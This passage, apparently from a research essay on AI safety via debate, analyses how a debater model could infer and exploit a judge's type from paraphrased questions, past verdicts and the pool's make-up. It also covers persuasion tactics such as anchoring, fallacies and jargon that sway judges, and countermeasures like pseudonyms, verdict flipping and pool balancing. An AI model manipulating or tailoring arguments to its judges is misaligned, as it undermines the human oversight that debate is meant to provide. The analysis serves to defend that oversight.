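| Medium: keep only the request | "How often do sheep regain consciousness after stunning, and who checks?" | Her own observation, and her challenge to the word "humane" | 2 | 46% |
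| Strong: make the request general | "How reliable are the methods that the ban would require?" | Sheep, consciousness and checks | 1.3 | 36% |

The light version removes the British idiom, which might help hide the judge's name if the debater were trying to work it out. It does little to hide her type, because it still reveals her profession and her concern. The medium version is arguably a better question than the original, since answering it requires facts that the other side can dispute. But if the debater answers that failures are rare, neither side will know that the judge has seen several.

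The strong version lets the debater avoid the question's point. The debater can cite figures for cattle and never mention sheep, so the judge has to ask another question to return to the point. The medium version would be a sensible default, with the judge able to restore a detail the answer depends on.

### Rewrites that change the question

Even light editing can change a question's meaning. "Did the company know?" and "Could the company have known?" differ by only a few words, but a debater could answer no to the first and yes to the second. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) argues that a meaning check has to catch a change in the strength of a claim however the surrounding text is phrased.

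Automatic similarity measures can miss a change of tone. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) found many paraphrases that scored high on similarity even though their sentiment had shifted. In one case, a mostly negative text became slightly positive. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that the positive tone of AI writing could turn an argument against something into an argument for it. In a debate, a friendlier version of a skeptical question would hide which way the judge is leaning, but the debater might then not realize that its evidence has not convinced her.

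Language models can check whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, though they do not always agree. Arefin and Hammad had two models check each of the 250 rewritten tweet histories this way. GPT-4.1 approved 97.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash approved 92.0%, an average of 94.8%. A judge's question would need to pass a stricter test than a yes-or-no judgment about a whole tweet history. If paraphrasing changed the meaning of 5.2% of questions, a judge who asked ten would have a 41% chance of having at least one altered.

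### Does the paraphraser add a slant of its own?

A paraphraser may shift the meaning of every judge's questions in the same direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human and AI revisions of the same essays. People changed the meaning slightly and in many directions, while three language models changed it more and in a common direction.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect on 13 contested topics. They asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts from human texts while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. They then used classifiers to score how strongly each text favored or opposed the topic. All the models shifted the posts on at least some topics, for example toward gun control and against atheism. Even posts that stayed on the same side of the issue shifted,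 so checking only which side a post supported would have missed these changes.

A model's stated opinions don't reliably predict how it will slant the text it rewrites. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was only moderate (r = 0.41). For example, the models expressed favorable opinions of atheism but tended to shift other people's posts against it. Designers would learn more by running matched questions from opposing sides through the paraphraser and measuring how far it shifts each one.

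To study the effects on a social network, Tsirtsis and colleagues model a simple slant as a pull toward a point that the AI treats as neutral:

rewritten opinion = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × neutral point

Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and a smaller m means a stronger pull toward the neutral point. Suppose, to exaggerate, that m is 0.5 and the neutral point is 0.7. A judge at 0.9 would appear to be at 0.8, and a judge at 0.3 would appear to be at 0.5. The pull halves the gap between them, which makes them harder to tell apart, but it also makes the opposed judge seem undecided.

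*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found a similar effect with older models. After the models had rewritten a text, classifiers were more likely to label its author a Democrat, even when the author was a Republican. This would hide some Republican judges from a debater, but only by changing what they appeared to say. A debater in training might also learn to correct for the slant, and could then still infer the judge's type from the distorted question.

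Letting the judge approve each rewrite is the most direct safeguard. The software could show both versions and ask the judge to accept the new one or say what is missing. Any edits the judge makes to the rewrite would bring back her own wording, so they have to go through the paraphraser too. The software should also release approved questions at fixed times, so the debaters cannot tell how many attempts each one took.

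Asking the judge to approve each paraphrase will not catch every change in meaning. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite earlier evidence that AI writing assistants can shift the opinions people express without their noticing. A judge might accept a polished version that goes further than she meant, and might even start to see the issue that way herself. Reviewing a sample of the paraphrases after the debates would show whether judges tend to approve changes in one direction.

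### Many questions from the same judge

Paraphrasing each question to hide the judge's identity may not hide it across a series of questions. In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) tested this with posts from 250 Reddit accounts. An attacker received a batch of rewritten posts from one account and ranked all the accounts by how well they matched. The score was 100 if the right account always came first and 50 if it always came second. Random ranking would score about 2.4.

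With one rewritten post per batch, the best version of Ma and colleagues' method held the attacker's score to 2.2, no better than chance. With 16 posts per batch, the attacker scored 39.8. Two earlier rewriting methods did worse, with attacker scores of 54.7 and 92.7.

Their method writes several versions of each post and selects among them jointly across the whole batch, favoring versions that make an account's two batches less alike and more like other people's. A debate paraphraser could do this only in part, because it has to release each question before the judge writes the next one. It would also have to keep a record of each judge's earlier questions. The method was less effective on very short texts, and most questions are very short.

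Small clues about a judge's type add up in the same way. Suppose 30% of the pool is rule-minded, and each rewritten question still has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 in favor of that type. After ten questions,

odds = (30/70) × 1.3¹⁰ = 5.9

so the debater's estimate has risen from 30% to about 86%. After one question it would have been 36%, and after five, 61%.

This calculation assumes that the ten questions are independent within each type and that they all point toward the same type. Repeated questions about the same promise would not be independent and would add little, and ten questions would rarely all agree with such a weak cue. Suppose the cue appears in 65% of questions from rule-minded judges and 50% of questions from the others. Its presence has a ratio of 1.3, but its absence has a ratio of 0.7 and is evidence for the other type. A rule-minded judge would typically show the cue in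 six or seven questions out of ten, leaving the debater's estimate between 33% and 48%. Reaching 86% would typically take nearly 60 questions.

Finally, the debater has to link questions from the same judge to one another. It can always do this within one debate, but a judge who asks five questions per debate would need about 12 debates to ask 60. If the debater can't link those debates, its estimate goes back to 30% at the start of each one.

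## What past verdicts reveal

The verdict is the hardest inference channel to close. Designers can delete an email address or reword a question without losing anything that training needs, but the verdict is the training reward, so it has to reach the debater in some form, even if the judge never asks a question. The debater can learn about the judge from a verdict whenever two types of judge would rule differently on the same arguments.

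One verdict reveals very little about the judge. The risk is that a debater can tell which verdicts came from the same judge and combine the evidence from them.

### Verdicts in context and verdicts in training

The software may put earlier results into the debater's context, such as the main arguments and winner of each of the last 16 debates before this judge. The debater can then estimate the judge's type as it reads, but it loses the estimate when the session ends.

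Training instead uses verdicts to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text, so that winning arguments become more likely and losing ones less likely. Training can teach the debater to argue differently for different judges only if something in its input varies with the judge, such as a permanent code number or a spelling habit. The debater can learn this even if it can't say what type of judge the cue indicates. Without such a cue, it can only learn what works on the judge pool as a whole.

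In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes on a related task. Four people had read pairs of sentences, decided whether one followed from the other, and explained their decisions. The researchers tried to make a small language model imitate each person. Its decisions matched the person's own 47% of the time when it received only an ID, 54% when its prompt also included 50 of that person's earlier answers, and 64% when it was trained on that person's work. The gap between prompting and training was smaller for much larger models.

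The trained versions used a separate set of added weights for each person. When Chen and colleagues trained one shared set and used only an ID to show the model whom to imitate, it was much worse at telling the four people apart. A debater normally has one set of weights for all judges, so it might also learn slowly from an ID alone. But debate training could run far longer than this experiment, which had only a few hundred examples per person.

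### How fast verdicts reveal a type

Suppose that rule-minded judges decide for the side that argues from duty 70% of the time, and outcome-minded judges do so 40% of the time. A debater doesn't know which type of judge it faces, so it starts by putting the chance that the judge is rule-minded at 50%. It then sees a series of verdicts from that judge, who is in fact rule-minded.

Each verdict multiplies the debater's odds by a likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms makes this easier to work with, because the evidence from separate verdicts then adds up.

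| Verdict | Likelihood ratio | Natural logarithm | How often a rule-minded judge gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the duty argument | 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 | +0.56 | 70% |
| Against the duty argument | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 | −0.69 | 30% |

The average evidence per verdict is

0.7 × 0.56 − 0.3 × 0.69 ≈ 0.18 nats

A nat is the unit of evidence when the logarithms are natural ones, and 0.18 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.2. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how strongly, on average, observations from one source count against the theory that they came from another. If type A accepts an argument with probability p and type B with probability q, the divergence is

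D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero only when p and q are equal, in which case verdicts reveal nothing about the type.

To be 95% sure that the judge is rule-minded, the debater needs odds of 19 to 1. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94, and dividing that by 0.184 nats per verdict gives 16 verdicts. If the judge were outcome-minded, each verdict would provide 0.19 nats, and the debater would need about 15 to be equally sure of that. If only 30% of the pool were rule-minded, it would need about 21 to identify a rule-minded judge with the same confidence.

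Sixteen verdicts carry enough evidence, on average, to make the debater 95% sure of the judge's type, but luck matters a good deal. If a judge accepts the duty argument 11 times out of 16, the debater will be 94% sure that the judge is rule-minded. If the judge accepts it 12 times, the debater will be 98% sure. About 7% of the time, a rule-minded judge's 16 verdicts would make the debater think the judge was probably outcome-minded. But a debater can start tailoring its arguments long before it is 95% sure. Five verdicts are enough, on average, to raise its estimate from 50% to 71%.

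The number of verdicts a debater needs to identify the judge's type depends heavily on how differently the two types rule. If they accepted the argument 80% and 30% of the time, the debater would need about six verdicts. If they accepted it 90% and 85% of the time, as they might when the facts favor one side, it would need about 270. A debater can therefore learn the most from past verdicts on contested moral questions, where knowing the judge's type is also most useful.

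The calculation assumes that there are only two types of judge and that the debater already knows the two acceptance rates. Real judges differ in many ways at once, and a real debater would have to learn the rates from other judges. It would also have to work out which argument decided each debate, so it would learn about the judge more slowly than the calculation suggests. It would learn faster if the judge also gave scores or written reasons, because these reveal more than the name of the winner alone.

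### Do judges rule consistently?

Past verdicts help a debater only if they predict future ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiment on choosing a stance, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each moral or contentious question many times, with different models arguing each side.

| Procedure | Verdicts per question | Average share for the same side | Share expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, speaking in turn | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
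| Debate, speaking simultaneously | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |

The last column, added here for comparison, assumes that the reported figures are the share of verdicts that went to whichever side won more often. Coin tosses score above 50% on this measure because one side usually gets ahead by chance, but Haiku was far more consistent than that.

Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in its verdicts. Another explanation is that some questions have a side that is easier to defend. If every judge would favor that side, Haiku's consistency comes from the question and reveals nothing about Haiku. The experiment used only one judge model, so it cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could separate them by showing the same debates to several judges and checking whether each agrees with its own earlier verdicts more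 than with the other judges' verdicts.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* comes closer to this test because it varied both the judges and the debaters. Each judge declared ties at nearly the same rate regardless of which models were debating, and the paper concludes that AI judges tend to keep their initial stance. The share of ties is an indirect measure, however, since a judge could declare the same number of ties while picking different winners in the other debates.

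AI judges also differ in consistent ways. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) had language models evaluate assessments of how risky particular merchants are to do business with. The models' biases ranged from −0.33 to +0.77 points, and each model's pattern persisted across the study's conditions.

People have stable habits too. The four people in the experiment by Chen and colleagues agreed with one another only moderately, and one of them chose "neutral" more often than the others. A classifier trained to tell which of the four had produced a set of answers was right 57.3% of the time from one answer and 96.4% of the time from 50, compared with 25% for guessing. These answers included written explanations, so verdicts alone would reveal less. This is a reason to keep a judge's explanations from the debaters, even after the debate.

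Verdicts can reveal what kind of judge made them, even without an explanation. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, built a detector that decides whether judgments came from a person or an AI model. It receives the judged texts and the scores, but nothing the judge wrote. It looks for patterns such as AI judges' tendency to favor long or polished texts. On comparisons between two answers, its F1 score was 63.9% from one judgment and 85.0% from 16.

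A debater is well placed to notice such patterns because it has read all the arguments. But telling people from AI models, as the successful detector did, is probably easier than telling one kind of person from another. That detector was a small program trained on labeled judgments. A general-purpose language model did little better than chance at the same task, even when the researchers gave it examples or summaries of the data.

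### Learning a person's taste from a few choices

Research on personalization measures more directly how many choices a system needs to see to infer a person's preferences. It aims to give users answers they like, which involves the same underlying problem as working out what a judge favors.

In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) recruited 960 people. Some saw a question about food, such as what to cook for dinner, and repeatedly chose between two answers. A system then used these choices to pick one of 20 candidate answers for them. When people followed their own tastes, they preferred this pick to the model's standard answer 79.2% of the time after five choices and 85.8% after ten. They preferred a random pick to the standard answer 43.8% of the time.

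The system reached these figures partly by choosing which answers to compare. A simpler version that compared random pairs reached 73.3% after five choices and 76.7% after ten. The simpler version is a better guide to debate, where a debater controls only one of the two cases the judge compares. The system also learned about each question separately, whereas a debater needs to learn a trait that carries over to the next question. Someone's choices about dinner, for example, may not predict their choices about anything else.

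*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tested learning that does carry over from one student to the next. Each simulated student asked 24 questions on four topics and, for each question, chose between two answers written in different teaching styles. The system used earlier students' choices to learn what kinds of student there were, and started with that knowledge for each new student. It eliminated 44–48% of the avoidable loss from picking styles at random.

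For debate, this means a debater could have a good idea of what types of judge exist before it meets a particular one, and would then need fewer verdicts to work out which type the new judge is. But all the students were AI models playing a role, and real people may be less consistent.

A system that learns from so few choices should still be uncertain, and some methods track this uncertainty. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much weight a person gives to different qualities of an answer, with a range for each weight. In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. *HyperTrace* (2026) keeps several possible descriptions of the user in plain language, such as "prefers cautious wording", and after each choice gives more weight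 to those that predicted it well. A debater could track several theories about its judge's type in the same way.

### Can a language model do this unaided?

These systems use statistical methods designed to learn from a record of someone's choices. Debaters are language models, which have often been poor at this.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models acted as booking assistants for 624 simulated travelers. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the traveler wanted. The flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The researchers compared the models with a program that perfectly updated its estimate of the traveler's preferences after each choice.

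| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on travelers' actual choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to copy the perfect program | 57% | 76% |
| The perfect program | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would score 33%, so the ordinary Gemma model learned almost nothing from five choices. Using 30 rounds instead made no meaningful difference to the untrained models. Training improved results meaningfully, including on hotel booking and online shopping, which the training had not covered.

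Debate training resembles the fourth row more than the fifth, because it rewards a debater based on the judge's decision. If the debater also sees the judge's earlier verdicts, training could teach it to use them. A test of an untrained model would then understate what the trained debater can infer.

The models in this experiment are also old, and the task was fairly hard, since a traveler could have any combination of four preferences. Models do better when they have only one thing to learn. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues showed models the results of tossing a biased coin. The models broadly updated as they should, and their errors came mainly from poor starting assumptions. A judge who accepts duty arguments 70% of the time is much like a biased coin, provided the debater already knows to count duty arguments.

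Working out what to count is harder. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) gave models a few answers preferred by simulated versions of famous people and asked for a description of each person's background and tastes. Each description was scored by how many words it shared with an accurate one. The descriptions by Zephyr, a small model, matched the right person hardly better than a random other person (0.23 compared with 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1). GPT-4's were only slightly more specific (0.29 compared with 0.26). Zephyr also predicted people's choices better from an accurate description of their preferences than from their names, which supports the view that a judge's type matters more than the judge's name.

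Newer work still finds that models make poor use of past choices on their own. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) compared two ways of predicting people's choices, using seven datasets on subjects such as transport and finance. The first showed a language model the person's past choices and asked for a prediction. The second asked the model for its initial assumptions about the person and had a statistical program update them. Asking directly was never significantly better and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. A debater's own guess may therefore miss much of what a set of verdicts reveals, so designers who want to know how much it reveals should run the statistical calculation themselves.

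Asking a debater about its judge can miss the effect of past verdicts, as it can with loaded terms. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) points out that a model can choose as if it were updating probabilities without computing them internally.

### Breaking the link between verdicts and judges

The US Supreme Court publishes each justice's votes by name, so anyone can study how a particular justice rules. Debate designers do not have to publish such a record, and they can limit what debaters learn from verdicts.

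Each debate starts with no earlier verdicts in the debaters' context, whether from stored memory or old transcripts. Debaters lose the chance to learn what a judge accepts as good evidence, but this is a small loss because designers can write down common standards and give them to every debater. Training can still use the verdicts to change the model's weights.

If the judge gets a new pseudonym for every debate, debaters cannot use it to link verdicts in context or learn to associate anything with it during training. But they can still link debates through the judge's questions, so fresh pseudonyms work only as well as the measures that disguise those questions.

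Rotating judges, with a cap on how many debates each one decides, limits the evidence about a judge even if debaters can link all of that judge's verdicts. With a cap of four, the verdicts in the earlier example would on average raise a debater's confidence about the judge from 50% to only 68%. The cap has to cover every debate whose result is used to train the same model, because copies of a debater share what they learn in training. The drawback is that designers need more judges, and each gets less practice.

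Mixing AI judges can also make their judgments harder to detect. On one set of ratings, the detector built by Li and colleagues had an F1 of 99.8% when the AI judgments came from one model, but as low as 66.9% when they came from several. A varied panel of AI judges would probably also make it harder for a debater to learn any one judge's habits.

A less detailed verdict gives debaters only the name of the winner, without a score or margin. When Li and colleagues merged a scale running from −3 to 3 so that it showed little more than which answer was better, their detector's F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7%. When they kept only one of the five scores each reviewer gave a conference paper, F1 fell from 97.2% to 72.3%. Training on only wins and losses is slower, because a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one.

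The software can pool results by reporting only how many debates in a batch a debater won. This doesn't help conceal the judge if one judge decided the whole batch. In the two-type example, the debater needs only the number of times the judge accepted the duty argument, not the order of the verdicts. But if the batch contains one verdict each from 16 judges, the total gives only about a sixteenth as much evidence about any one judge as that judge's own verdict would. Pooling also hides which arguments won, so the debater learns more slowly from its successes and mistakes.

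Withholding all verdicts until a series of debates is over prevents a debater from adapting to the judge during the series. The verdicts still reveal just as much once they arrive, so delay helps most if the same judge never appears in a later series.

### Flipping some verdicts at random

Designers could also make each verdict weaker evidence of the judge's identity by having the software reverse it with a fixed probability before releasing it, without telling the debaters whether it was reversed. Survey researchers use a similar method, called randomized response, to ask people about embarrassing behavior.

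Suppose the software flips 25% of verdicts. Rule-minded judges then appear to accept the duty argument 60% of the time, because 75% of their acceptances and 25% of their rejections come out as acceptances:

0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6

By the same calculation, outcome-minded judges appear to accept it 45% of the time, so the gap between the types of judge shrinks from 30 points to 15. The evidence from each verdict is roughly proportional to the square of the gap. Each verdict therefore provides only about a quarter as much evidence, and the debater needs 65 verdicts instead of 16.

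| Share flipped | Apparent acceptance, rule-minded / outcome-minded | Nats per verdict | Verdicts needed for 95% | Privacy budget (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% / 40% | 0.184 | 16 | No limit |
| 10% | 66% / 42% | 0.117 | 25 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 60% / 45% | 0.045 | 65 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 54% / 48% | 0.007 | 409 | 0.4 |

The last column gives the same kind of privacy budget as for rewriting with random noise. Flipping verdicts is an example of local differential privacy, meaning that the software adds noise to each verdict separately before anyone else sees it. With a flip rate of f, the budget is

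ε = ln((1 − f)/f)

If the software flips each verdict with a probability of 25%, no single released verdict can have a likelihood ratio above 3, or a log-likelihood ratio above ln 3 (about 1.1). The software must randomly choose whether to flip a verdict only once and keep the result. If it made a new random choice every time it released the same verdict, a debater could take the majority and recover the original.

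The guarantee weakens quickly as verdicts accumulate, because their budgets add up. For 16 verdicts from one judge, the limit on the combined ratio is 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, which rules out almost nothing. The two types in the example are much harder to tell apart than in this worst case because they often rule alike, but the guarantee doesn't assume that they do.

Flipping verdicts at random makes a quarter of the training labels wrong. Because the flips are random, the better argument still wins more often on average, but its advantage halves, so training needs roughly four times as many debates to measure it equally well. Flipping therefore slows the debater's learning about good arguments about as much as it slows its learning about the judge.

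Recruiting more judges hides each judge's type about as well as flipping verdicts does, and it takes fewer debates. Suppose 1,000 judges give 16 verdicts each, enough for a debater to become about 95% sure of a typical judge's type. If designers flip 25% of the verdicts, they need about 64,000 debates instead of 16,000 to get the same training signal. If the same 1,000 judges decide all of them, each gives 64 verdicts and the debater is again about 95% sure. If 4,000 judges share the work, each gives 16 verdicts and the debater reaches only about 67%. Without flipping, those 4,000 judges could decide the original 16,000 debates with four verdicts each, which would hold the debater to about 68% and leave every label intact.

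## What the make-up of the judge pool reveals

Spreading debates over thousands of judges hides each judge's identity, but not what most of the judges have in common. If 80% of them care most about outcomes, a debater that always argues from outcomes will suit most judges without knowing anything about the one it faces. The debater might guess that percentage from public information about the people who do this kind of work. It might also learn to argue this way without forming any view of the pool, because training on the pool's verdicts reinforces whatever wins most often.

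### Who the judges would probably be

The closest thing to a working judge pool is the workers AI companies pay to compare and grade chatbot answers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) collected what the companies have published about these raters, and the detailed figures date from 2022. OpenAI described 40 contractors, 53% of them in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic's raters all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. For later models, OpenAI gave no further details, and Anthropic said little except that it works with several companies that manage data workers.

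Newer figures come from the labeling industry and its critics. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which the data supplier Scale AI commissioned, surveyed about 900 US annotators and found that 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce. Another supplier's report, Labelbox's *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* (2025), puts average pay for its experts at $50–75 an hour. But *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers for the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that median pay was $15 an hour and that a quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. The surveys probably reached different parts of the same workforce. The most recent description, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), mentions laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and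 recent graduates with advanced degrees.

A debater could reasonably expect the judge to be a fairly young graduate, but those traits are a poor guide to how the judge will rule. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose between two ways of acting in various situations, and their choices were consistent across nationalities, ages and genders.

A debater may learn more from how a company selects its judges. OpenAI screened its 2022 contractors partly for agreement with its own researchers. Such a pool is probably more uniform than the population it comes from, and a debater familiar with the company's views could more easily guess the judges' views. A pool of laboratory staff could be more uniform still. If every judge is a copy of one AI model, the base rate is 100%, and hiding the judge's identity achieves nothing once the debater has trained on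 that model's verdicts.

### How training combines the judges' views

Chatbots usually learn people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that score highly. Debate would work in much the same way if a model trained on human verdicts did most of the judging, as Irving and colleagues suggested.

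The reward model normally doesn't know which rater made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that standard training then ranks the options by Borda count, a long-established voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning when a randomly chosen rater compares it with each of the other options:

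Borda count of a = average over options b of P(a random rater prefers a to b)

For example, suppose the question about the scientist and her invention has three possible answers. She could stop working on it, keep working but go public about the danger, or keep working and stay quiet. In a pool of 100 judges, 60 are outcome-minded and rank the answers in that order. The other 40 are rule-minded and think she promised to finish, so they rank going public first, staying quiet second and stopping last.

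| Answer | Preferred to stopping | Preferred to going public | Preferred to staying quiet | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Go public | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Stay quiet | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Going public wins because no judge ranks it last, even though 60% of the judges would rather she stopped. Stopping would overtake it only if more than two-thirds of the pool were outcome-minded.

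A blinded debater that chose its own answer and trained against this reward model would learn to defend going public. It would find the answer that best suits the judge pool without inferring anything about any judge.

The outcome could be different if debaters trained directly on verdicts, against copies of themselves. Once most opponents defended going public, a debater could win 60% of its debates by arguing that she should stop, so both debaters would move toward that answer. Training against a fixed opponent is closer to Borda count. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes methods that raise a model's chance of being preferred to a fixed reference model. If the reference model gave all three answers equally often, ranking the answers by their average chance of beating it would give the same order as Borda count.

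The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of options is equally likely to be compared. Real training compares whichever answers the models tend to give, which can change the ranking. The example also assumes that the arguments don't change anyone's mind.

Borda count doesn't measure how much each judge cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants. If 80% of its users come from high-income families, most will slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to leave the grants out, although the other users badly need the information. Similarly, even when the judges' identities are hidden, a debater may learn to skip a point that only a minority of judges care about, including when that point should decide the question.

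Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 outcome-minded judges falsely ranked going public last, its Borda count would fall to 40%, and stopping would win with 60%.

Designers can measure how much these hidden differences matter without recording who the judges are. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings from people who had judged either how helpful or how harmless an answer was. The model predicted a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The answers explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness scores and 77% in the harmlessness scores, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two sets. Designers could train a similar model on debate verdicts to find which questions divide the pool, and so where knowing the judge's type would help a debater most.

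### How much of the advantage blinding removes

Suppose that tailoring an argument to the right type of judge raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and tailoring it to the wrong type lowers that chance by 6. A debater that knows every judge's type gains 10 points. A blinded debater can still tailor its argument to the most common type. If that type's share of the pool is p, the debater gains on average

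10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6

| Judge pool | Best strategy for a blinded debater | Points it gains | Points blinding removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one type | Play to that type | 10 | 0 |
| 80/20 | Play to the majority | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 70/30 | Play to the majority | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 50/50 | Play to either type | 2 | 8 |
| Three equal types | Don't tailor | 0 | 10 |

Guessing pays when 16p − 6 is above zero, which means p must be above 6/16, or 37.5%. In general, the threshold is

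loss / (gain + loss)

With only two types of judge, the larger type makes up at least half of the pool, so with these numbers it is always worth guessing the judge's type. A debater would do better with an untailored argument only if the pool had at least three types and none was above the threshold, or if a wrong guess did more harm than a right one did good.

The make-up of the pool also determines how useful other cues are. Suppose 75% of one type of judge and 25% of the other use a certain phrase, a likelihood ratio of 3. In an evenly split pool, seeing whether the judge uses the phrase makes the debater 75% sure of the judge's type and raises its average gain from 2 points to 6. In the 80/20 pool, the same cue doesn't help. Even when it suggests the judge is in the minority, the chance of that is only 43%, so the debater should still play to the majority. Paraphrasing the phrase would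 therefore protect only the evenly split pool.

### What a wrong guess costs

The 10 and 6 points are invented, and the evidence on the real figures is mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 people in the United States. Each person read six short appeals from charities and could donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals were generic, some matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and the rest targeted someone with the opposite traits. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might read an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals each person read, and people wrote the other half.

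The second experiment produced these averages:

| | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness of AI-written appeals, from 1 to 7 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Share of the bonus donated per appeal, all writers | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |

In both experiments, readers rated AI-written appeals less persuasive when they targeted the wrong person than when they were generic, but donations did not differ significantly between the two kinds of appeal.

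Whether a debater should tailor its argument to a guess about the judge's type depends on whether ratings or donations are the better guide to verdicts. If ratings are, a right guess doesn't help and a wrong one does harm, so the debater should not tailor its argument until it is sure of the type. If donations are, a right guess helps and a wrong one does almost no harm, so the debater should always guess. Donations are arguably closer to verdicts, because both are choices with consequences, but in the first experiment correct tailoring did not significantly increase donations either.

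An ordinary wrong guess about the judge may hurt a debater less than the experiments suggest, because the mismatched appeals were usually wrong about all four traits. It may also hurt more, because the experiments had no opponent to point out that the appeal didn't fit the judge.

### Persuasion that needs no guess

Some tactics work without any information about the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) had language models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories with known solutions. The researchers then changed one side's speeches using one of four tactics: anchoring the judge on early information, using fallacies, adding jargon or making the speeches longer. They applied each tactic sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. The 369 participants each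 judged one debate.

The tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), although the models knew nothing about the participants. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

The average may be higher than it would be for tactics in general, because Liu and colleagues first tested each debate on six AI judges and kept it only if the tactic swayed at least one of them and moved none the other way. They also told the models which tactics to use, so the study does not show whether debate training would produce the same tactics. But training would reinforce a tactic that works on most judges more than one that works on only one type of judge.

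If a tactic gains 8.6 points with every type of judge, blinding cannot reduce that advantage, because the debater gets those points whether or not it knows who is judging.

Better judging might help. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used a tactic chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose the side that had used it 63% of the time. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Careful readers may do better at everything, so these differences do not prove that training judges would work. Participants were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Designers can prevent this order effect by running each debate in both orders with different judges.

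### Balancing the pool

Designers can reduce what the base rate reveals by recruiting equal numbers of each type of judge. In the earlier example, moving from an 80/20 pool to an even one lowers a blinded debater's gain from 6.8 points to 2. But an even pool makes every remaining cue more useful to the debater, so balancing works best with paraphrasing and the other measures.

To balance a pool, designers need to know which traits affect verdicts. Quotas for nationality, age and gender would probably do little, because the 550 raters made similar choices across those groups. A questionnaire about moral outlook would be more useful, but designers would have to hide the answers from the debaters.

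If recruiting more judges of the minority type is too hard, designers can give those judges' verdicts more weight in training. In an 80/20 pool, counting each minority verdict four times gives both types equal influence. This makes training noisier, because 100 verdicts weighted this way are only about as informative as 64 unweighted ones.

Balancing the pool also changes whose values the debaters learn to satisfy. If 80% of the public puts outcomes first, an evenly split pool gives the other 20% far more influence than a representative pool would. Some designers may want that protection for minorities, but balancing is a political choice as well as a way to hide the judge's identity.

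### Hiding the pool's make-up

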